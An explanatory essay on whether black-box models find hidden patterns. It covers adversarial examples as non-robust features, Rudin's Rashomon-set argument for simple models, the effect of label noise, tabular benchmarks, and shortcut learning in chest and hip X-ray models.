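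In a popular collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and models trained to recognise blond hair also tend to use gender. Gender is irrelevant to hair colour, but Bell and Wang think this correlation is unlikely to do much harm.

Human-likeness is the sense of "spurious" that bears most directly on hidden patterns. It counts a pattern as spurious if human experts would not use it, so any pattern they cannot see is spurious before anyone has tested it. Critics of black boxes who appeal to human-likeness therefore assume what they need to show. Bell and Wang note that this standard also conflicts with the wish to build systems that outperform people, and that psychologists have no complete account of human vision for a model to match. Generalizability is a fairer test, because a pattern that nobody can see may pass or fail it.

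### Pictures that look mislabelled

The best-known experiment on patterns that people cannot see came out of research on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. For example, a network may classify a photograph of a dog as a cat after changes too faint for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the networks were responding to something in the data that really does predict the label. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as glitches.

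They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ out of a set of small permitted changes:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

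A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but tiny changes can reverse it.

To find out whether such features predict anything by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a network on the photographs with their correct labels.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a target class and altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
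3. They gave the altered photograph the label of the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

To a person, the labels in the new training set look wrong. The researchers picked the target classes at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that all dogs might become cats, for example. The fixed rule is a harder test because a network that learned from the visible shapes would then call every real dog a cat. They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet.

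| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (reduced set) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The faint changes therefore contained information about the target classes that also applied to ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

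### The replies

Several researchers repeated or extended the experiment and questioned what it meant. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations had added faint traces of ordinary, visible features. He trained a simple model that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on the random-target pictures, so these traces probably explain some of the original result. With the fixed-rule pictures it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the fixed-rule result was better supported, and Ilyas and colleagues said they had designed that version with this concern in mind.

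Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without altering any pictures. He trained a network briefly, used it to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 that it labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on these photographs and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. In another experiment, he had a network that recognised handwritten digits label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network trained on the clothes with these labels recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

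Wallace proposed that the labels had transferred to the second network what the first had learned, a process called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this agreed with their own account. In their experiment, the second network could have a different design from the first, so it could not simply have copied the first network's weights. The labels had to transfer features, and the second network could do well on ordinary photographs only if those features were useful.

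Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He altered pictures to fool one network while ten others still classified them correctly. His alterations almost always fooled their target, but they fooled a newly trained network in the same way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard method. A network trained on his altered pictures and their wrong labels got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right. It had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels, so it mislabeled ordinary photographs of dogs too. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

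Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a later challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, arguing that a truly useful feature should help under several methods of training, not only when a network learns from labels. Using another of Ilyas and colleagues' procedures, they made one set of pictures with only robust features and one with only non-robust features. They then trained networks on each set in four ways, three of which did not use labels. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy that the original pictures gave under every method, while those trained on non-robust features kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that are specific to one style of training.

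This is good evidence that the two kinds of feature differ, but weaker evidence that non-robust features are unreal. A method that learns without labels might ignore a faint signal because nothing in its training rewards using it. The signal could still carry information about what is in the picture.

The original experiment also tested only on held-out photographs from the same collection. It shows that some predictive patterns are invisible to people, but not that those patterns would hold in photographs collected by someone else. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) allows for both possibilities, since it distinguishes non-robust features that are entangled with meaningful ones from others that are accidents of the dataset.

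### Neither noise nor a property of the object

More recently, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the source of adversarial examples inside the network. They start from the idea that networks store more features than they can keep separate, which researchers call superposition. Because these features overlap, switching one on slightly disturbs others. An attacker can nudge many unrelated features a little, and the disturbances add up to a large change in the feature that matters.

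Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more overlap between features were generally easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. The evidence from a full-sized image network is weaker, because they could measure overlap only indirectly and could not change it directly. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account with the earlier one. In the same toy setting, networks trained to resist attacks stored fewer features and dropped the ones that Ilyas and colleagues would call non-robust.

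If Gorton and Lewis are right, the faint changes that make a network classify an image of a dog as a cat need not resemble anything about cats. They work because of how the network packs its features together. They can still carry information about cats, because the features they disturb are useful. A second network could presumably learn from them only if it packed its features in a similar way.

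A pattern like this would be an *artefact*, a systematic effect of the interaction between an instrument and the world. It happens the same way every time, so it is not noise, but it is not a property of the object either. People on a platform hear the pitch of a train's horn fall as the train passes, although the horn has not changed. Someone who knows how the effect arises can use it to calculate the train's speed.

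A closer comparison comes from signal processing, where engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves. The sum overshoots beside the jump, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In an electrocardiogram, it could help someone time the beats but would make it dangerous to set a pacemaker using the voltage.

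Artefacts complicate the hidden-pattern argument because a black box could predict well from one without finding anything that belongs to the disease. Its predictions might even be reliable, but nobody can say when they will mislead without knowing how the artefact arises. Non-robust features, which people can't see, may be artefacts, real structure, accidents of the photographs, or a mixture, and it is not yet known which.

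The table gives clearer examples. "Hidden" here means that people would not spot the pattern by looking through the pictures or records.

| | Real | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | The tides vary with the phase of the moon. | Every orange object in a set of photographs is a basketball. |
| **Hidden** | A light is on when an odd number of its ten switches are up. | In Wallace's experiment, the look of a piece of clothing predicts which digit it has as a label. |

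## Can a simple model find whatever a complex one finds?

In his 2001 essay "Two Cultures", Leo Breiman named two observations about prediction. The *Rashomon effect*, named after a 1950 film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder, is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The *Occam dilemma* is that accuracy and simplicity conflict, so anyone who wants the best predictions has to accept a model that is hard to understand.

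If the Occam dilemma held everywhere, it would support step 4 of the hidden-pattern argument, that no readable model could have found what the black box found. But in her 2025 essay, Rudin argues that Breiman's first observation undermines the dilemma, which was his second. If a dataset has many good models that differ greatly, she argues, some are likely to be simple.

Bruce Hoadley raised much the same objection in a comment on Breiman's essay. His credit scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network, and he reported that all his models with between 27 and 36 borrower characteristics did equally well on the test sample, which he recognised as the Rashomon effect. He recommended medium-sized decision trees with an additive model in each leaf, which he said were both accurate and interpretable. Breiman replied that Hoadley's case was an exception, whereas Rudin thinks such cases are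 the norm.

Rudin and Breiman disagree partly because they mean different things by "simple". Rudin believes Breiman was thinking only of linear models and CART trees. A linear model changes a person's risk score by the same amount for every year of age, but the risk of re-arrest falls with age and then levels off. A *generalized additive model* can follow this shape because it has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the heights of the curves. A person can still check each curve on paper, so Rudin counts such models as simple.

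### The Rashomon set

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, tried to turn this reasoning into a theorem. They published a later version in 2022 as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. Let F be a class of models, L̂(f) the average loss of model f on the training data, and f̂ the model with the lowest loss. The *Rashomon set* with tolerance θ is

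R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

For example, if the best tree in a class gets 27% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree in the class that gets at most 28% wrong. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of models in the class that belong to the set.

When a larger share of models are good, a simple one is more likely to be among them. Suppose that a complex class contains 100,000 models, of which 1% are good, and that the simple models are a random sample of the class. Semenova, Rudin and Parr calculate that 526 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that the best of them does about as well as the best complex model. If only 0.1% of the class is good, it takes 5,156 simple models.

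They acknowledge that nobody would choose simple models by random sampling. Their main theorem instead makes two assumptions:

- **Closeness:** for every good complex model, there is a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much the outputs of two models differ.
- **Smoothness:** models with similar outputs have similar losses. If two models are within δ of each other, their losses differ by at most Kδ, for some constant K.

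A ball of radius δ around a complex model contains every model within that distance. Some simple model is that close, so it is in the ball. If the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set, that simple model is good too. The set therefore has at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls that fit inside it, since each ball contains a different one. A larger Rashomon set has room for more balls.

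This argument depends heavily on the closeness assumption. If a simple model lies within δ of the best complex one, smoothness already keeps its loss within Kδ of the best, however few good models there are. A large Rashomon set gives people more simple models to choose from, but it cannot help if no simple model comes close to the good complex ones.

No decision tree with 100 leaves comes close to the correct rule for the light with ten switches. Rudin and colleagues accept that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the labels without noise.

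For ordinary tables of data, they argue that simple models come close to complex ones because shallow trees approximate deeper ones well. They add that any set of boosted trees, in which each small tree helps correct the errors of the earlier ones, is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that deeper tree could have too many leaves for anyone to read.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they suggest an indirect sign. If many different methods do about equally well on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and it may be worth searching for a readable model. When they tested increasingly complex classes of models on 52 datasets, the best model's error always fell at first, then hardly changed while the share of good models shrank. The level of complexity at which the error levelled off was often a good one to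 choose.

### From noise to simpler models

The packing argument assumes a large Rashomon set but doesn't explain why a dataset would have one. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute large Rashomon sets to noise in the outcomes, and their explanation has four steps.

First, label noise increases the variance of the loss. Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong, and a mistake scores 1 and a correct answer 0. The variance of these scores is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If random noise then flips 30% of the labels, the measured error rises to 34% and the variance to 0.34 × 0.66, or about 0.22.

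Second, a wider spread makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new cases. The main term in their bound on the difference is

√((2σ²/n) · log(|R|/ε)),

where σ² is the largest variance among the good models, n is the number of training cases, |R| is the number of good models, and ε is the probability that the bound fails. If σ² rises from 0.09 to 0.22 and nothing else changes, this term becomes about 1.6 times as large.

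Third, an analyst who checks complex models on fresh data finds that they do worse than expected and switches to a simpler class. Semenova, Chen and colleagues simulated this on four real datasets by flipping some of the labels and using cross-validation, a series of held-out tests, to choose the depth of CART trees. The more labels they flipped, the shallower the chosen trees became.

Fourth, simpler model classes contain a larger share of good models. Allowing trees one more level adds many more bad trees than good ones. The researchers proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions, and measured the same trend for trees and linear models on 19 datasets. The packing argument then suggests that even simpler models may do about as well.

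This is a reasonable explanation of why simple models often do well on small, noisy datasets, but its second and third steps depend on the amount of data. A larger n offsets a larger σ², so an analyst with enough cases may have no reason to give up complex models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues also say that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, not on tight mathematical bounds.

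Methods can also perform about equally well on data with little noise. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is one example. Almost any method does well on it, which Rudin and colleagues attribute to the large distances between its classes.

### How noise shrinks a gap

A short calculation shows how random noise affects the difference between two models. Suppose a model is wrong about a share e of the true labels, and chance then flips a share q of the labels, where q is less than one half. The model now counts as wrong if it was wrong and the label stayed the same, or if it was right and the label flipped. Its measured error is

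e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q = q + (1 − 2q)e.

If a second model's true error is higher by d, its measured error is q + (1 − 2q)(e + d), so the measured gap between the two is (1 − 2q)d. With q = 0.3, a true gap of 5 points shrinks to 2. Semenova, Chen and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy, so 30% is high but possible.

A gap of 2 points is easy to miss. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of an accuracy of 73%, about the level of the best models in the FICO contest, is

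√(0.73 × 0.27 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 points.

The standard error is slightly larger here because even a perfect model would score only 70% with 30% of the labels flipped. If researchers tested the two models on separate samples of 1,000 cases, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, as large as the gap between their scores. Testing both models on the same 1,000 cases would reduce it to about 1 point if they disagreed on 10% of the cases.

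However, for any q below one half, the better model still has the lower expected error, and a test on 100,000 cases would clearly show a 2-point gap. Rudin told Scallan that noise makes it harder to tell simple and complex models apart statistically, "which is why simple models are able to perform as well". But a gap may exist even if a test can't detect it. Noise actually makes a complex model worse only if it interferes with training, which again depends on how much data there is.

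What the gap means in practice depends on where the noise comes from. If the flipped labels are clerical errors, the better model is right about 5 more people in every 100, although the test shows only 2. If they come from chance events in people's lives, such as a new job that keeps someone from reoffending, the better model predicts only 2 more outcomes in every 100. In Rudin's main examples, re-arrest and loan default, the noise comes mostly from chance events.

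The same algebra explains a result by Boner, Chen and colleagues in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, a 2024 paper that Rudin co-wrote. Suppose a program looks for the decision tree that minimizes error plus a penalty λ for each leaf. Flipping each label with probability q multiplies every difference in error by 1 − 2q but leaves the penalty unchanged. On average, training on the noisy labels is therefore equivalent to training on clean ones with a penalty of λ/(1 − 2q). With q = 0.3, a penalty of 0.01 acts like one of 0.025, so an extra leaf is worth adding only if it lowers the true error by at least 2.5 percentage points, instead of 1. When the researchers flipped labels in re-arrest and credit data, the best trees lost leaves roughly in line with the formula.

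Noise also makes features look more alike. According to another of their formulas, flipping 30% of the labels in a large, balanced dataset would lower one feature's AUC from 0.9 to about 0.66 and another's from 0.7 to about 0.58, shrinking the gap between them from 0.2 to about 0.08. More features then seem nearly as good as the best one, which gives analysts more ways to build a good model.

These proofs assume that every label is equally likely to flip, but real noise is probably uneven. A scan might be enough to predict the outcome for some patients but give little information about others, and a complex model could have a large advantage in the first group. Boner and colleagues say that uneven noise would need other techniques, and that their results do not immediately extend to common losses that depend on how far a prediction is from the decision boundary as well as whether it is right.

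### Is the problem noisy, or is the pattern missing?

In her 2025 essay, Rudin uses the theory to explain why she divides problems into noisy and non-noisy ones. She writes that complex networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems "because they can't".

The theory doesn't support a claim as strong as "can't", because it requires simple models that come close to the good complex ones, and its argument about noise is strongest when data are limited. The amount of noise also depends on the inputs, though the theory treats it as a fixed property of the problem. Two borrowers with identical credit records may have very different spending habits, so adding their bank transactions to the data could reduce the noise in predicting default, and might also give a complex model more patterns to find.

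It is also hard to measure how much of the error is noise. If every method gets about 73% of cases right, the errors on the other 27% may be due to chance or to a pattern that none of the methods can find. Suppose a researcher had perfect records of the ten-switch light but tried only linear models and trees with up to 100 leaves. None of the trees could be right about more than 55% of the switch combinations, so she might well conclude that the light was mostly random.

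Boner and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume the best current methods are already close to the limit of accuracy for problems like predicting re-arrest. This is plausible, because researchers have tried many kinds of model on those problems and a list of past offences is unlikely to determine what someone will do over the next two years. The assumption is less secure for predicting sudden cardiac death from an electrocardiogram, because researchers may not have fully explored the raw signal.

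### Results on tables of data

For re-arrest and credit, the results agree with Rudin. In slides about their paper, Boner and colleagues list eight datasets on which a small decision tree matches the accuracy of black boxes:

| Re-arrest data | Leaves | Credit data | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 7 | Australian | 5 |
| Broward County | 9 | German | 4 |
| COMPAS | 5 | Give Me Some Credit | 5 |
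| National Institute of Justice | 10 | FICO | 5 |

Rudin and colleagues report that two other readable models also came close to the black boxes in accuracy on the FICO data. An additive model with 11 features was 72.4% accurate, and a small tree was about 72% accurate. The two models are quite different, since the tree depended on combinations of features and the additive model used none.

Accuracy is a crude measure of whether a simple model has found everything a complex one has. A tree with five leaves can give at most five different risk estimates, so many borrowers get the same estimate. A complex model could match the tree's accuracy and still rank those borrowers better.

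Black boxes do better in a broader comparison. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that they considered realistic prediction tasks. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers support claims to have the best model, divides these into 30 yes-or-no problems, 8 with more than two classes, and 13 that require predicting a number. Erickson and colleagues excluded datasets whose labels came from a fixed formula, which removed the cases where Rudin's theory expects simple models to do badly.

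The researchers compared 16 methods. Two of these, linear or logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine, produce models that people can often read. The explainable boosting machine is an additive model that can also include pairs of features. After the researchers tuned the methods and combined several versions of each, the top four were all black boxes, two of them neural networks (TabM and RealMLP) and two of them programs for boosted trees (LightGBM and CatBoost).

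A network called TabPFNv2 outperformed the other methods on 33 of the smaller datasets, which had at most 10,000 training cases and 500 features. Erickson and colleagues describe the margin as large. TabPFNv2 learns from other tables in advance. To predict outcomes for a new table, it takes that table's training rows as part of its input and needs no further training.

TabPFNv2's earlier training may be one way around the argument that noise limits how much complexity a dataset can support. Most of the model's complexity comes from that training, so a small dataset doesn't have to support all of it. However, two of the TabArena researchers helped create TabPFNv2, so the caution about people testing their own methods applies to them too.

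The TabArena rankings use Elo ratings, a system from chess based on how often one method beats another, so they do not show how large the gaps between methods are. A 400-point lead means that one method should beat another in 10 of 11 comparisons, whether by 10 percentage points or by 0.1.

A more recent comparison shows that a method can win on most datasets with only slightly higher average accuracy. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) tested AutoGluon and H2O, two systems that build models automatically, on 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. AutoGluon was more accurate on 24 of them and H2O on 4, which is equivalent to an Elo lead of about 310 points. Yet AutoGluon's average accuracy was less than a percentage point higher, at 88.3% compared with 87.5%, and the average AUCs were 0.856 and 0.852. Both systems mainly produce black boxes, so this comparison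 doesn't show how readable models would do.

TabArena is good evidence that black boxes win more often than simple models on tabular data, but weak evidence that they win by much. It left out the optimised small trees and scorecards that Rudin recommends. It also used the features as given, whereas Rudin says that most of the accuracy in her manhole project came from repairing the data.

### Finding the simple model

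A good simple model can be hard to find even when we can prove that it exists. For trees, rule lists and several other readable forms, finding the best model can be NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large problem.

Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different samples of the data. They recommend first training black boxes to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with newer programs that build readable models. One of these, TreeFARMS, lists all the good small trees for a dataset instead of only the best one. Researchers used it to collect the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data. An expert can look through such a list for a tree that makes sense.

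When such a search succeeds, the existence theorem is unnecessary. But this approach works only if the class of models is small enough to search and the columns of the table are already meaningful.

That second condition most seriously limits the theory as a reply to claims about hidden patterns. In the theorem, a simple class is smaller or less flexible, but not necessarily one that people can read. A network with 10,000 weights could count as simple next to one with 10 million. When a model predicts a noisy outcome from raw input, such as sudden cardiac death from an electrocardiogram, the theory might support using a smaller network, but people still might not be able to read it.

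A small decision tree could split on the voltage at single moments in the trace, or the brightness of single pixels in a mammogram. Such a tree is unlikely to come close to any good model, so the closeness assumption probably fails. It may hold once somebody supplies a better feature. Rudin's team did this for mammograms by measuring the difference between the left and right breasts, but they found that feature by studying a black box.

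### Equal accuracy from different patterns

Two models with the same accuracy may have found different patterns. If two models are each 73% accurate, they could disagree about as many as 54% of the cases if they never made a mistake about the same person. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) describes models that perform indistinguishably on held-out data but process it in substantially different ways.

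The FICO models differ in this way. Rudin and colleagues scrambled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss increased:

| Model | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Additive model by Rudin's team | 1% | 8% | 0% |

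The features that matter most to one model hardly matter to another. This does not prove that the models found different patterns, because two features may carry much of the same information, so that one model uses the first and the other uses the second.

Still, the table shows why equal accuracy cannot establish Rudin's original suggestion that a readable model might uncover the *same* patterns as a black box. It establishes only that a readable model can predict equally well, perhaps using different patterns, which may be enough for a bank. A scientist who wants to know what the black box has found would need to compare the two models' predictions and the features behind them. The packing argument does provide, for each good complex model, a simple one that makes similar predictions, but only because it assumes that such simple models exist.

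Multiplicity is also a problem for defenders of black boxes. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 neural networks that differed only in random parts of training, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. Networks with nearly the same accuracy disagreed about individual cases and seemed to rely on different inputs. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer good networks but more disagreement among them, so the size of a Rashomon set is a poor guide to how much its members differ. If one network relies on a faint pattern and an equally accurate one does not, the first network's accuracy is not evidence that predicting well requires that pattern.

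Woźnica and colleagues warn that when several models perform well, people can choose whichever one supports the explanation they prefer, a practice called x-hacking. In their tests, H2O produced fewer good models than AutoGluon, but the features that mattered varied more among H2O's models. Breiman suggested combining many good models into one to avoid choosing between them, but Fisher, Rudin and Dominici point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) that there may also be many equally good combinations.

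Rudin sees the abundance of good models mainly as an advantage, since people can choose one that is fair or fits what experts know. But if the pattern is new to the experts, they need other evidence to choose between the models, because the models score about equally well on the held-out test.

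## How do models come to rely on accidents of the data?

Training favours any feature that lowers a model's average error, whether it comes from the patient's lungs or from the X-ray machine. A model can therefore come to rely on an accident of data collection even if its program has no bugs. When the data contain both an accident and a sign of disease, training tends to favour whichever is easier to learn.

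### The easier feature wins

Suppose that every X-ray of a sick patient in a training set has a bright marker in the corner and a faint cloudy patch in the lungs, while X-rays of healthy patients have neither. Let x₁ be 1 if the marker is present and −1 if it is absent. The patch changes the pixels only a tenth as much, so let x₂ be 0.1 or −0.1. A simple model computes the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

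and predicts disease if s is positive. Both weights start at zero.

At each step, the usual training method changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature. Both features match the label every time, so w₂ stays a tenth of w₁ however long training goes on. A sick patient's score is therefore w₁ + (0.1w₁ × 0.1) = 1.01w₁, and the marker supplies 99% of it. If a new hospital X-rays a sick patient without a marker, her score is −w₁ + 0.01w₁ = −0.99w₁. The model classifies her as healthy, even though lung patches predicted the disease perfectly in the training set.

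These figures don't carry over exactly to deep networks, which are more complicated, but the physician John Zech saw signs of the same tendency in one. In a 2018 blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, he looked at which parts of chest X-rays influenced a network's predictions. The network seemed to rely more on areas outside the relevant organ when predicting pneumonia than when predicting an enlarged heart. Zech thought this was probably because pneumonia is harder to see.

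### Two hospitals

Relying on an accident of the data can also greatly improve a model's test score. Suppose two hospitals each send 1,000 X-rays to a research team. Hospital A treats sicker patients, so 30% of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 2% at hospital B.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 700 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 980 |

A model that recognises only the hospital gives every X-ray from A a risk of 30% and every X-ray from B a risk of 2%. To find its AUC, pick a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without:

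- In 54.7% of such pairs, the sick patient is from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly.
- In 2.6%, the sick patient is from B and the healthy one from A, so it ranks them wrongly.
- In the other 42.7%, both are from the same hospital. The model gives them equal scores, which counts as half right.

The AUC is therefore 0.547 + 0.427/2, or about 0.76. If a is the share of sick patients who come from A, and b is the share of healthy patients who do, the general formula is

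AUC = ½ + (a − b)/2.

Within either hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. The model's risk estimates are correct on average, since 30% of patients at A do have pneumonia. But the model can't help a doctor at A decide which of her patients are ill.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found something close to this in real data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in the labels of 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained networks on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai, and from both, then tested them on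 new patients. These were the AUCs:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it did about as well as a network trained only on that hospital's data. Most of its apparent advantage came from comparing patients at one hospital with patients at the other. A model that ignored the images and used only each hospital's rate of pneumonia scored 0.861 on the pooled set.

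The network had also learned something about pneumonia that carried over to new hospitals, since it scored 0.815 in Indiana. Both single-hospital networks scored lower, but the Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the difference could be due to chance.

To test whether the hospitals' different pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

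| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, knowing the hospital didn't help, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied the training data. As the rates moved apart, its score rose at those hospitals but not in Indiana. By the formula above, a model that recognised only the hospital would score about 0.71 on the sets with rates of 9% and 1%, and about 0.76 on the most uneven ones. This experiment is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop in performance, because the researchers changed the suspected cause while keeping the overall rate and the size of the sets the same.

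Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of those from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side were especially informative, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

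Such clues remain even when a model is trained at a single hospital. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so recognising the department could help a model predict it.

Differences in labelling may also have contributed. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays marked pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. A network that recognised Mount Sinai was therefore partly predicting how broadly the labels defined pneumonia.

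### COVID-19 from two sources

In the two-hospital formula, a model that recognises only an image's source gets a perfect AUC of 1 if every sick patient comes from A and every healthy one from B. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often had data much like this, because they combined new collections of COVID-19 X-rays with older collections of X-rays from other patients. Joseph Janizek, who studied the resulting models with Alex DeGrave and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington, calls the problem "worst-case confounding". He told the university's Allen School (2021) that corrections for milder confounding do not work when the source and the disease match perfectly.

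The networks in this study lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The team had expected problems because training data on such a new disease were scarce. They also trained networks on a second dataset from a single region, which should have had less confounding, but performance dropped by a similar amount on outside data.

A drop like that can have other causes. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model scored an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set covered a longer period, ending 11 months later, and the virus and the patients may have changed over that time.

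DeGrave and colleagues therefore looked for the shortcuts directly. They made *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. They also edited images by hand and used a second kind of network to transform them, which can show what changes to an image alter the prediction. The maps highlighted the lungs and the left-right markers. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, they also highlighted text, arrows and the corners of some images. Together with the drop in performance, these results are good evidence that the networks relied at least partly on shortcuts.

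DeGrave also gave the example of a model that rates a patient as more likely to have COVID-19 because the X-ray suggests the patient is elderly. Older patients might really be at higher risk, so the association could hold elsewhere. But a doctor who took the result as a finding about the lungs would be misled.

### Hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues had data on many possible confounders, so they could test whether a model's predictions depended on them. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. From the images alone, their models predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The models also predicted all 19 of the other variables the researchers tried, including the model of scanner (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a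 priority (AUC 0.79).

The researchers then made the test harder by pairing each of the 207 X-rays that showed a fracture with one that didn't, taken from as similar a patient as possible. They repeated this, matching on more factors each time.

| How researchers chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
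| Also matched on scanner, department, priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

After the fullest matching, the model did no better than chance. Matching did not hide the fractures, so a model that could detect them should still have done so. It had apparently been predicting fractures from signs of who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them.

The design of this model made that outcome more likely. Badgeley and colleagues used a network already trained on everyday photographs. They reduced its description of each X-ray to ten numbers and fitted a logistic regression to those. The ten numbers captured 68% of the variation among the images, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. The other 32% could easily have included the signs of a faint crack in a bone. The researchers say they chose these simplifications to train many models quickly, not to build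 the best one.

A better-designed model passed the same test. William Gale and colleagues built a hip-fracture network in Australia that scored an AUC of 0.99, and it still scored 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues matched the patients. Gale's system first located the hip joint, then examined that area at high resolution, and it had about twice as many training images. The Australian records had fewer variables to match, which made the test less strict, but the result is still good evidence that a black box can detect fractures without relying on age, sex or the other recorded variables.

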